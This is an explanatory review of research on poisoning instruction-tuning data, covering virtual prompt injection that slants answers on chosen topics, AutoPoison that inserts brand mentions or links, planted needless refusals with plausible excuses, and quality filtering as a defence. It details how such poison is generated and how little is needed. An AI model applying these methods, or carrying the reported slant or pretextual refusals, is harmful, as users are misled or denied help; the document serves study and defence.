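# Poisons that steer opinions or insert promotion in instruction tuning, and whether later alignment removes them

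## What are these poisons, and what training follows them?

A language model first learns only to continue text. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then teaches it to answer requests by imitating example answers. These examples come from many contributors, and a person who slips some of their own into the collection can plant a behaviour in every model trained on it. Such examples are called poison. The poisons that steer opinion or insert promotion don't change a model's test scores. They make it speak well or badly of a chosen subject, mention a brand, or refuse harmless requests. Developers usually train a model further after SFT, on data the attacker never touched, but few experiments have directly tested whether that later training removes the planted behaviour.

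In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) replaced 520 of the roughly 52,000 instruction-tuning examples for Alpaca, a small chat model built on Meta's Llama. The replacements were questions about Joe Biden with subtly unfriendly answers. ChatGPT then rated the tone of answers to 200 new questions about Biden. The share rated negative was 0% for the clean model and 44.5% for the poisoned one. The negative share went from 0 to 1.5% for questions about Kamala Harris and from 35.5 to 36.0% for questions about Donald Trump, and the quality of answers to general requests hardly changed.

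The slant is easy to miss. When asked about Biden's stance on gun violence, the clean model described him as a strong supporter of prevention and listed his proposals. The poisoned model listed much the same proposals, but added that many critics find them too weak and that Biden has not done enough. Yan and colleagues call the attack virtual prompt injection because the model behaves as though each question about Biden included a hidden instruction to be negative.

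### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. It trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text such as web pages, code and academic papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which the developers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then did "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text and deliberately included some instruction data. So instruction examples can reach a model before SFT begins.

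SFT keeps the next-token objective and changes the data to pairs of a request and a response. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ is the example response. The response's token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a token. The loss falls as the model gives the example response a higher probability. The loss has no term for truth or balance, so if an example response includes an unfriendly sentence about Biden, training makes that sentence more likely along with the rest of the response.

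SFT data comes from varied sources. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's examples. Some crowd-sourcing projects let volunteers sign up anonymously, which *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) identifies as an opportunity for attackers. OpenAI has also collected prompts from its customers.

Preference training comes next in many recipes. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labellers pick the better response, and developers fit a reward model that scores responses so as to agree with the picks. An algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the language model to maximise

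$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, with $\phi$ its weights, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's responses have drifted from that copy's, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

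Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Read backwards, that solution expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to one prompt share that extra term, so it cancels when one compares them. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). It is easiest to read with a shorthand, $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures on a log scale how much likelier a response has become than it was under the reference model:

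$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Now $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other symbols keep their meaning. At the start the model equals its reference, so $h_\theta$ is 0 for both responses and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change the weights most.

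The reference model in RLHF and DPO is normally the SFT model. If the SFT data contained the poison, both methods start from the poisoned model and penalize moving away from it.

It also matters where the pairs come from. In the textbook version, the SFT model writes both responses, so a labeller might see its slanted answers and reject them. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice people would rather reuse public preference datasets, in which case no judge sees the poisoned model's answers about Biden. Current practice mixes the two. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss family of open models in which the smaller model was trained on fresh "online" pairs and the larger on both online and ready-made pairs.

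A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for tracing training data, calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier". The verifier compares a mathematical answer with the known answer, or runs code against tests. RLVR uses only problems that can be checked this way, which excludes questions asking for an opinion of a politician.

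The order of the stages varies. Olmo 3's main models went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, while the developers of Apertus 1.5 put RLVR before DPO. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, puts a round of SFT last for its largest model. The developers train five specialists with reinforcement learning, merge their weights into one model, and then run SFT on demonstrations. No later training would follow a poison in that last round. K2-Horizon's 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models do get a brief preference stage after SFT, but its pairs target one fault, a tendency to fall into repetitive loops.

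### The attacker's position

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also tampers with the training and hands over a finished model. The attacks on instruction tuning are data poisoning. The attacker can add some examples but cannot see the weights, choose the training method or alter the model once it is in use. Yan and colleagues describe two ways to add these examples. An attacker can publish a useful-looking dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or sell annotation services. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the ability to add training data is the most common assumption in current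 work on fine-tuning attacks. Stronger attackers, who edit weights directly or distribute poisoned add-on modules, appear less often.

An attacker has to get the poisoned examples past anyone who inspects the data. In research on classifiers, poison that can pass a human check is called "clean-label", meaning that every poisoned example carries its correct label. Open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* adapts the idea by requiring poisoned responses to be grammatical, make sense and still answer the request. Its attack, AutoPoison, uses another language model to write such responses. The attacker also wants benchmark scores to stay the same, since a drop would lead the developer to look for a cause.

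Li and colleagues also list persistence among attackers' aims. Fendley and colleagues define it broadly, as continued influence on the model after further fine-tuning on clean data, after defences, or on a new task. Measuring it requires an unpoisoned control model that has gone through the same later stages. For example, Alpaca trained without poisoned data was negative about Trump in 35.5% of answers, so anyone who tested only the poisoned model would have attributed its 36.0% to an attack.

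### How they differ from a jailbreak backdoor

Much of the research on removing planted behaviour concerns backdoors, in which a trigger in the input switches the behaviour on. Early attacks used a rare string, such as "cf", which ordinary users seldom type. In a jailbreak backdoor, a dangerous example, the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb unless the trigger appears, so the backdoor benefits the person who knows the trigger.

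Opinion bias affects ordinary users, who trigger it unknowingly when they ask about a particular topic. Inserted content, such as a brand name in an answer, also reaches unsuspecting users. AutoPoison's version needs no trigger, and Yan and colleagues liken its effect to a hidden prompt that applies to every input.

A poison that causes needless refusal does nearly the opposite of a jailbreak backdoor. It makes the model refuse reasonable requests, with a plausible excuse each time so that users suspect nothing, while a jailbreak backdoor weakens the model's tendency to refuse. Li and colleagues treat both as shifts in the same boundary, toward over-refusal in the first case and under-refusal in the second.

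The difference that probably matters most for later training is how visible the fault is. Nearly every developer has a written rule against bomb instructions, and a safety test can look for them, but a lukewarm paragraph about a politician or a passing mention of a restaurant chain breaks no such rule. Evidence that a training stage removes jailbreak backdoors is therefore weak evidence that it removes a slant.

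### Three things called "sentiment steering"

The term covers three different effects in the literature, and results for one say little about the others.

One kind of poison makes a model misread other people's opinions. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, gave an early demonstration that poison in instruction data can spread to other tasks. They fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, using about 500 examples from each, and poisoned five of the ten. The poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text containing the phrase "James Bond" as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples, roughly 2% of the fine-tuning data, a 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive, across thirteen tasks absent from its training. With 100 correctly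 labelled examples, the rate was still 55.6%. Stopping training after two passes over the data instead of ten cut the rate for the mislabelled poison to 21.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

Those models misjudge other people's reviews but express no view of James Bond. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues made models break down whenever the phrase appeared, producing outputs that averaged two characters, which is even less like a persuasive slant. They studied only instruction tuning, not RLHF, so their results do not show how preference training would have affected the poison.

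"Sentiment steering" can also refer to an attack that makes the model reply with the same insult whenever a rare string appears in the prompt, whatever the question. Researchers can easily score this by searching for the insult, but any user who saw it would know at once that something was wrong.

In the remaining sense, the one in the Biden case, the model's answer fits the question but leans towards or against a topic. From here on, "sentiment steering" refers only to this. It goes back to work on "model spinning" in *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021). Earlier backdoors made a model give a wrong label or a fixed piece of text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw that tasks such as summarising have many acceptable outputs, so an attacker can make the model choose a slanted one and still be accurate.

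Their method requires the attacker to control training. They took a summarising model of 140 million parameters and placed a trigger word in copies of its training articles. They then passed the model's word probabilities to a second model that rates sentiment, and adjusted the summariser to make the rating positive. Other terms in the loss kept the summaries faithful and preserved the model's normal behaviour on articles without the trigger. On news articles containing the trigger, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, compared with 40.3% on articles without it. Overlap with human-written summaries, measured by a standard score, fell from 41.7 to 40.2.

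Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested whether the slant could reach a victim through a poisoned dataset, a poisoned pretrained model or a poisoned summariser. For the dataset, they added 79,960 positive summaries written by the spun model to the 204,045 originals, so 28% of the combined dataset was poisoned, far more than Alpaca's 1%. A clean model trained on this mixture gave positive summaries for 53.7% of articles with the trigger. They also planted the slant in a general pretrained model, then trained it to summarise on clean news data. It gave positive summaries for 47.6% of such articles, against 41.2% for an unspun model. Lastly, they trained a finished spun summariser further on the clean news data, and its share of positive summaries fell to 44.8%. The slant had originally raised that share by 24.1 percentage points, and 3.6 points of the increase remained. This is an early measurement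 of how clean supervised training affects a planted opinion, but the summariser was small, the attacker had controlled its training, and no preference stage followed.

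## How does virtual prompt injection bias answers on a chosen topic?

Yan and colleagues needed far less poison than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, and they didn't need to control the training. The attacker picks a trigger scenario, which is a kind of request, such as any question about Joe Biden, and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a request fits the scenario, the poisoned model is meant to answer as if the virtual prompt had been added to the end of it.

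Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all possible requests and $\mathcal{X}_t$ the ones that fit the scenario. With $p$ for the virtual prompt and $\oplus$ for joining two pieces of text, the attacker wants a model $M$ that behaves like this:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{a response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nobody can list every question about Biden, so a short description such as "discussing Joe Biden" represents $\mathcal{X}_t$. Yan and colleagues kept both this description and the virtual prompt out of the training data so that an inspector would find no suspicious instruction there. The model therefore has to infer from examples which questions fall within the scenario and what the virtual prompt would have asked for.

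### From question to trained behaviour

Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate varied questions on the topic. They then had a "teacher" model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answer each question with the virtual prompt attached. They removed the virtual prompt afterward, leaving each answer paired with the question alone. The same teacher had generated Alpaca's ordinary examples, so the poisoned examples probably resemble the rest of the dataset in style.

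For example, the teacher receives the question "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" followed by an instruction to be negative, and writes a competent but critical analysis. The training example contains only the question and the analysis. After training, a user who asks about the plan might read that it is ambitious but "lacks the detail needed to ensure its success", while a user who asks about Donald Trump's plan gets an ordinary account of his attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act. The experiments used a milder virtual prompt, an instruction to make the sentiment "subtly more negative", and only when appropriate.

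The training loss explains why this works. Write $q(y \mid x \oplus p)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ when it sees both the question and the virtual prompt. On the poisoned examples, SFT minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x \oplus p)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The teacher's answers depend on $p$, but the model being trained receives only $x$. For each question, this loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ equals $q(y \mid x \oplus p)$, meaning that the model answers the question alone as the teacher answered it with the instruction. Developers use the same idea for harmless purposes in context distillation, which builds a fixed prompt into a model's weights so that nobody has to supply it again.

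If the training data also contain honest answers on the topic, the best solution is a blend. With a fraction $s$ of the topic's examples poisoned, and an unprompted teacher writing the others, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = s\,q(y \mid x \oplus p) + (1-s)\,q(y \mid x)$$

Poisoned examples' share of the data about Biden matters more than their share of the whole dataset. Alpaca's original data mention Biden in only seven instructions, so a few hundred poisoned examples outnumber them.

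### The experiment

Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca, a cheap research model built by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*), who generated its training examples for under $500 and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama on them in three hours. Yan and colleagues repeated this process with the 520 poisoned examples added, using a separate run for each topic (Biden, OpenAI and abortion) and each direction of slant.

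ChatGPT wrote the 200 test questions for each topic, and a limit on word overlap kept them from being near-copies of the training questions. ChatGPT also rated the sentiment of the answers from −5 to +5. Any score below zero counted as negative, so the percentages measure how often answers were negative, not how negative they were. For example, the poisoned model's answer on Biden and gun violence scored −2.

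The results for the negative slant, with several comparison models, were as follows.

| Model | Negative on Biden (%) | Negative on OpenAI (%) | Negative on abortion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Alpaca with added clean examples on the topic | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Clean Alpaca with the instruction written into the prompt | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca with AutoPoison-style data | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
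| Alpaca with virtual prompt injection | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| Teacher with the instruction written into the prompt | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

The model trained on clean topic examples had the same added questions in its training data as the poisoned model, but with answers the teacher wrote without the virtual prompt. It was no more negative than ordinary Alpaca, so neither the extra training on Biden questions nor the teacher's own opinion of Biden produced the slant.

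When the instruction was written openly into the prompt, clean Alpaca followed it poorly and was negative about Biden in only 11% of its answers. The poisoned model was negative four times as often without seeing any instruction, so the attack can't depend on Alpaca's own skill at following one. The poisoned model had learned from answers that a more capable model wrote.

AutoPoison also has a teacher answer questions with a hidden instruction attached. In this comparison, Yan and colleagues kept the teacher, the instruction and the number of examples the same, but drew the questions at random from Alpaca's data. Most of these questions gave the teacher no reason to mention Biden, and the slant was much weaker. A strong slant therefore requires that most of the answers produced under the hidden instruction be about the topic. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoPoison, which is meant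 to affect answers on every subject.

Each attack was also tested on nine contrast topics to check whether the model had become more negative in general. As the results for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump showed, the Biden poison spread little to other politicians, and the other two attacks also had little effect on other topics. The poison against OpenAI raised negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%, the largest spillover in any of the three attacks, and those about Google from 1.4% to 2.4%. The poison against abortion raised negative answers about euthanasia from 7.3% to 10.2% and lowered those about capital punishment from 33.0% to 30.5%. With about 200 questions per topic, chance alone can produce differences of two or three points, and only the DeepMind increase is near the limit of what chance would explain. Closely related topics tend to shift slightly more than distant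 ones. To avoid this, an attacker could add balanced examples about the related topics.

### Why some topics moved further than others

OpenAI was the easiest topic to bias and abortion the hardest, at least when the attack aimed for negative answers. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because the pretraining text contains a great deal about abortion, which people have argued about for decades, while OpenAI is a newer subject on which the model has less to unlearn.

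The last two rows of the table suggest a simpler explanation, that the poisoned model was less negative about abortion because the teacher was. On all three topics, the poisoned model ended up within five percentage points of the teacher with the instruction in its prompt. Pretraining may still be the ultimate cause, but if so, it affected what the teacher would write rather than what Alpaca would learn.

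The results for positive slant support this reading. The poison raised the share of favourable answers about abortion from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger shift than for Biden or OpenAI. Clean Alpaca was already favourable to Biden in 82.5% of answers and to OpenAI in 82.0%, which left little room for an increase, and the poison raised these shares to 93.0% and 97.0%. If long exposure to debate had fixed the model's attitude to abortion, the poison should have had little effect in either direction.

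### How much poison, and how large a model

Yan and colleagues also varied the amount of poison. With 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of Alpaca's data, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative. With 52 examples the share was 40%, and it stopped rising beyond 520. This is partly because a negative answer would be a bad answer to some of the test questions, such as those that ask whom Biden served under as vice president or what he achieved. Even when directly instructed to be negative about Biden, the teacher model gave answers without negativity more than half the time.

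An attacker therefore needs very few examples, provided that the dataset contains little else about the topic. Yan and colleagues tested that condition by holding the poison at 0.5% of the data, about 260 examples, and adding increasing amounts of unpoisoned examples about Biden. The formula above predicts that the model will blend the two kinds of answer in proportion, so the share of negative answers should fall from 44.5% in step with the poisoned share of the Biden examples. The measured figures are close to this prediction.

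| Clean Biden examples added (% of Alpaca's data) | Negative answers predicted by proportion (%) | Negative answers measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44.5 |
| 0.25 | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
| 0.75 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| 1.0 | 14.8 | 13.0 |

Even with twice as much clean material as poison, 13% of answers were negative, compared with almost none for a clean model. Adding clean examples is also a limited defence, because a developer can't write balanced ones for every subject that someone might want to slant. These clean examples were in the same training stage as the poison. Clean examples added in a later stage may act differently, because the model would see no more poison while learning from them.

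Larger models were no harder to steer. The 13-billion-parameter Alpaca was about as easy to steer as the 7-billion one. For sizes up to 65 billion, Yan and colleagues switched to LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Negative answers on Biden rose steadily with size, from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. On OpenAI they rose from 61.0% to 72.5%, with a dip at 13 billion. The abortion poison hardly worked at 7 billion, where the poisoned model gave 16.0% negative answers and the clean model 12.5%, but at 65 billion the gap widened to 28.0% against 15.5%. Presumably a more capable student imitates the teacher more closely. The attack was weaker with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, which had given the 7-billion model 44.5% negative answers on Biden, 72.0% on OpenAI and 32.0% on abortion.

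### Inserted code and a harmless use

The method can also change the code a model writes. In another run, the scenario was any request for Python code, and the virtual prompt told the teacher to insert a harmless line that prints "pwned!". The line appeared in 39.6% of the poisoned model's solutions to 164 programming problems and in none of the clean model's. It appeared in only 3.0% of the poisoned model's answers to questions about Java. Poisoning didn't reduce the share of problems solved at the first attempt, which was 12.8%, compared with 9.8% for clean Alpaca.

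This behaviour was harder to plant than a slant. It first appeared when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, ten times the share that already had a marked effect on answers about Biden, and the effect grew until 2%. The student fell well short of its teacher, which inserted the line in 95.7% of solutions when told to. Yan and colleagues suggest the line was hard to teach because the training examples were requests for whole programs while the test involved completing unfinished ones, because the line could appear anywhere in the code, and because it had nothing to do with the request, so training may have treated it as noise. Critical remarks about Biden, in contrast, are relevant to a question about him. The line's irrelevance would also explain why the 13-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour less readily than the 7-billion one.

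Clean data also worked better here. With the poison fixed at 0.5%, the line appeared in 29.3% of solutions when the data contained no clean Python examples, and in 1.2% when clean examples outnumbered the poison two to one. If the rate had fallen only in proportion to the poison's share of the Python examples, it would have been nearly 10%. A developer is much more likely to have plenty of clean Python code than balanced writing about one politician.

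Yan and colleagues showed that a virtual prompt can also be benign by planting the instruction "Let's think step by step" for mathematical problems. Accuracy on a school-level test rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, and answers became more than three times as long. Adding the same instruction directly to the prompt of an unpoisoned Alpaca model gave only 8.6% accuracy.

### The slant lowers judged quality

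GPT-4 rated the quality of answers from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities. The Biden poison lowered the average on general requests from 5.1 to 5.0, which a developer would hardly notice. It clearly lowered the quality of answers on the poisoned topic itself.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Negative slant | Positive slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 7.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
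| OpenAI | 7.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Abortion | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

The teacher's ratings fell by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7 on Biden, when it received the negative instruction openly. The loss therefore comes from the slant itself, not from damage that poisoning does to the model.

GPT-4's ratings suggest how later training might affect the bias. If a judge marks down slanted answers, preference training could discourage them, provided the judge sees answers on the topic. The effect would be weaker for flattering answers, which lowered average ratings by 0.7 to 1.0 points, than for hostile ones, which lowered them by up to 2.6. But GPT-4 rated answers one at a time here instead of choosing between two, and individual ratings can run against the average. In the samples that Yan and colleagues print, a glowing answer about Biden's foreign policy received 9 for quality, while clean Alpaca's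 neutral list of challenges received 7. The slanted answer was longer and more detailed, and a judge comparing the two might well have preferred it.

Human readers may be worse than GPT-4 at spotting the bias. Yan and colleagues read the outputs and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources, which an annotator working quickly through pairs of answers would probably not do.

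### Filtering the data by quality

Poisoned answers fall in quality when the virtual prompt is removed because they no longer quite fit their questions, so a strict judge of answer quality should reject them. As a defence, Yan and colleagues borrowed a filter from *AlpaGasus* (2023), a method for training a better model on less data. ChatGPT scores the accuracy of every training example from 0 to 5, and the developer keeps only those that score at least 4.5. Even on clean data, the filter kept only 9,229 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples, or about 18%.

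It kept between 9,139 and 9,260 examples from the poisoned datasets. The poison percentages that Yan and colleagues report for these smaller datasets correspond to the following numbers of poisoned examples that remained, out of 520.

| Planted behaviour | Poison in the filtered data (%) | Poisoned examples left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative on OpenAI | 0.03 | 3 |
| Inserted Python line | 0.07 | 6 |
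| Positive on OpenAI | 0.13 | 12 |
| Negative on Biden | 0.15 | 14 |
| Negative on abortion | 0.70 | 64 |
| Positive on abortion | 0.90 | 83 |
| Positive on Biden | 1.14 | 106 |

In the first four cases, training on the filtered data gave a model that behaved about like a clean one. In the other three, the effect weakened but did not disappear. Discarding 82% of the examples at random would have left about 94 poisoned ones, so the filter did no better than chance against praise of Biden and hardly better against praise of abortion. Clean Alpaca already answers favourably about Biden most of the time, and little in such answers would lead ChatGPT to mark them as inaccurate.

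Later poisons have been even harder to filter. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) hid advertisements in summaries of product reviews. A model that rated training examples for bias scored these summaries about the same as clean ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed every detectable reference to the target from their poison, and none of eleven data-level defences reliably stopped it. Similar filters did catch more conventional attacks.

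Yan and colleagues also tried to correct the poisoned models during use by adding a request for accurate and unbiased answers to every prompt. This had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca, but it worked better on GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model that they poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. There, negative answers on Biden fell from 29% to 12%. The rate for an unpoisoned GPT-3.5 was 0.5%.

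### What came after the poisoned stage

The virtual prompt experiments did not test whether later alignment removes the poison. Taori and colleagues' Alpaca recipe uses only supervised fine-tuning, and they write that they had "not designed adequate safety measures". The experiments therefore tested every Alpaca model straight after the poisoned fine-tuning. The appendices add larger models, more contrast topics and the mixtures of clean and poisoned data, but no later clean fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues call the attack persistent in the sense that the attacker need not alter the model's inputs once it is in use.

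In the GPT-3.5 test, the poison came after OpenAI had aligned the model. The result shows that earlier alignment did not prevent a slant, and leaves open whether later alignment would remove one.

On the Hugging Face page for the first version of the paper, *Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, a reader objected that the attack seemed to need the final fine-tuning step and that 0.1% of a large dataset could be too many examples to slip in unnoticed. The research team replied that developers rarely check the data they download and that instruction-tuning sets are small. Llama 2's developers, for example, stopped after collecting 27,540 examples, and 0.1% of that is about 28. The reply included no experiment in which training continued after the model was poisoned.

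## How does AutoPoison insert brand names and needless refusals?

AutoPoison, which Shu and colleagues present in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, makes a model advertise or refuse requests on any subject, not only on a topic the attacker has chosen. As in virtual prompt injection, a helper model answers requests while following an instruction that is left out of the training data.

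### From an ordinary example to a poisoned one

The attacker takes an existing training example, made up of an instruction $p$ and a response $r$, and puts an extra sentence $c$ in front of the instruction. The helper model $\mathcal{O}$, which was GPT-3.5-turbo in most of the experiments, answers the two together. The attacker then deletes the extra sentence and swaps the new answer in for the old one:

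$$(p,\; r)\;\longrightarrow\;(p,\; r_{\text{adv}}),\qquad r_{\text{adv}}=\mathcal{O}(c\oplus p)$$

For content injection, the attacker uses the extra sentence to request an answer that includes "McDonald's". If the instruction is to give three dinner-party ideas, the helper might propose an evening of McDonald's burgers and fries. The dataset then pairs an ordinary request with a usable answer that names a restaurant chain. After training on such examples, one model answered a request for dinner-party ideas with a "McDonald's-themed" party where guests dress up as the chain's characters. For the refusal attack, the attacker uses the extra sentence to tell the helper to explain why it can't answer the question.

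Shu and colleagues see an advantage in having a language model write the poison. Other language models already assign fairly high probability to such text, so training can raise that probability without changing the model much, and with little loss of fluency.

### No particular topic

The attacker picks the instructions at random, so the poisoned examples share only the brand or the refusal. Either can therefore appear in an answer about programming or Japanese hot springs. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) also uses McDonald's but ties it to a topic. Its poison makes a model call McDonald's a famous AI company when a user asks about AI companies.

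AutoPoison's effect is weaker because it targets every subject, so its examples compete with the whole dataset, unlike poison about Biden. In the blending formula given earlier for virtual prompt injection, $s$ becomes the poisoning rate. With 10% of the data poisoned, a model that fitted the data perfectly would mention McDonald's in at most about 10% of its sampled answers. Chaudhari and colleagues got a much stronger effect with far less poisoned data by limiting their bias to one task. With 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the data, their model gave biased responses on that task 69.4% of the time.

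A poison without a trigger is also easier to find. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) makes this point about an attack that has the model forward users' prompts to the attacker's server. The version that does so on every input has the widest reach, but anyone who samples a few outputs at random will see it. AutoPoison is harder to spot because it affects only some answers, but if 3% of a model's answers name McDonald's, a developer who reads 100 random answers has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. The same 100 answers might well include none to a question about Biden. During preference training, a judge who compares the model's own answers to everyday requests will probably see the brand too.

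### How often the brand appeared

Shu and colleagues used a dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses by GPT-4. They randomly selected 5,200 examples and poisoned between 520 and all of them, or 1% to 10% of the dataset. Any selected examples they didn't poison stayed in the dataset with their original responses, so every model trained on the same instructions. They trained three sizes of OPT, an open model family from Meta, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

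Shu and colleagues tested the models on Dolly, a collection of 15,011 examples written by people. Its requests differ in style and subject from the machine-generated training data, so a brand mention there means the behaviour has spread beyond the kind of request the model trained on. For comparison, they made a cruder poison by inserting the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random place in the original responses.

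AutoPoison produced more brand mentions as the poisoning rate rose, and larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones. The crude insertions had less effect. But even the highest share of answers naming McDonald's in Shu and colleagues' charts is below 8%.

A model that named McDonald's in even 1% of its answers would be doing so far more often than normal. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reused AutoPoison's poisoned data and 1,500 of the Dolly instructions, and measured two small unpoisoned models, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b. They named McDonald's in at most 0.07% of answers, or one in 1,500, which is less than a tenth of that rate.

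The figures also depend on how the OPT models generated text. Shu and colleagues had them choose the most likely token at every step, so the mentions must come from requests where the brand had become the most likely continuation. If training had simply given the brand a 10% chance in every answer, it would almost never have appeared. A chatbot that samples tokens according to their probabilities might mention the brand more often, or in stranger places.

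Model size alone doesn't determine how well the poison works. With up to 5% of the data poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter Llama mentioned the brand about as often as the largest OPT model, but the newer Llama 2, also with 7 billion parameters, mentioned it less often. One model isn't enough to show that newer models are generally less susceptible.

### Other brands and another helper

AutoPoison also works with targets less famous than McDonald's. Shu and colleagues repeated the attack on the smallest OPT model, at a poisoning rate of 5%, with an Italian restaurant called Ristorante Pecorino, an invented shop called Snake Emporium, and a link to a YouTube video. All three attacks worked, but each target appeared in fewer than 300 of the roughly 15,000 answers. The attack worked best with the invented shop, and Shu and colleagues don't explain why. Possibly the model had no prior associations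 with the name "Snake Emporium" that would make it less likely to appear in some contexts.

The link may be the most worrying case, because a link can lead anywhere. The test counted only exact copies of the address. The models also learned to introduce the link in ways that suited the request. The 1.3-billion-parameter model offered it as a source of information to a user asking about a Wisconsin ballot, and described it as a helpful video to another who wanted help with a first date in San Francisco.

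Generating the poison with Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller open model, instead of GPT-3.5-turbo made little difference to the number of McDonald's mentions. An attacker can therefore generate it on their own hardware, without a commercial service that might notice the requests.

### Needless refusals

Refusals are harder to count than brand names because a model may apologise and then answer anyway, and because developers want some refusals. Shu and colleagues counted only "informative" refusals, which decline the request and give a reason. To find these, they selected answers containing the phrase "as an AI" and used GPT-3.5-turbo to classify them.

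The poisoned models' reasons for refusing sound like real limitations of a chatbot. When asked which US state produces the most pineapples, an unpoisoned model answered Hawaii, while the poisoned one replied that it had no access to current data. In another example, a poisoned model declined to explain in detail how airplanes fly because the subject requires a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. A user who knows that chatbots lack some information might accept either excuse.

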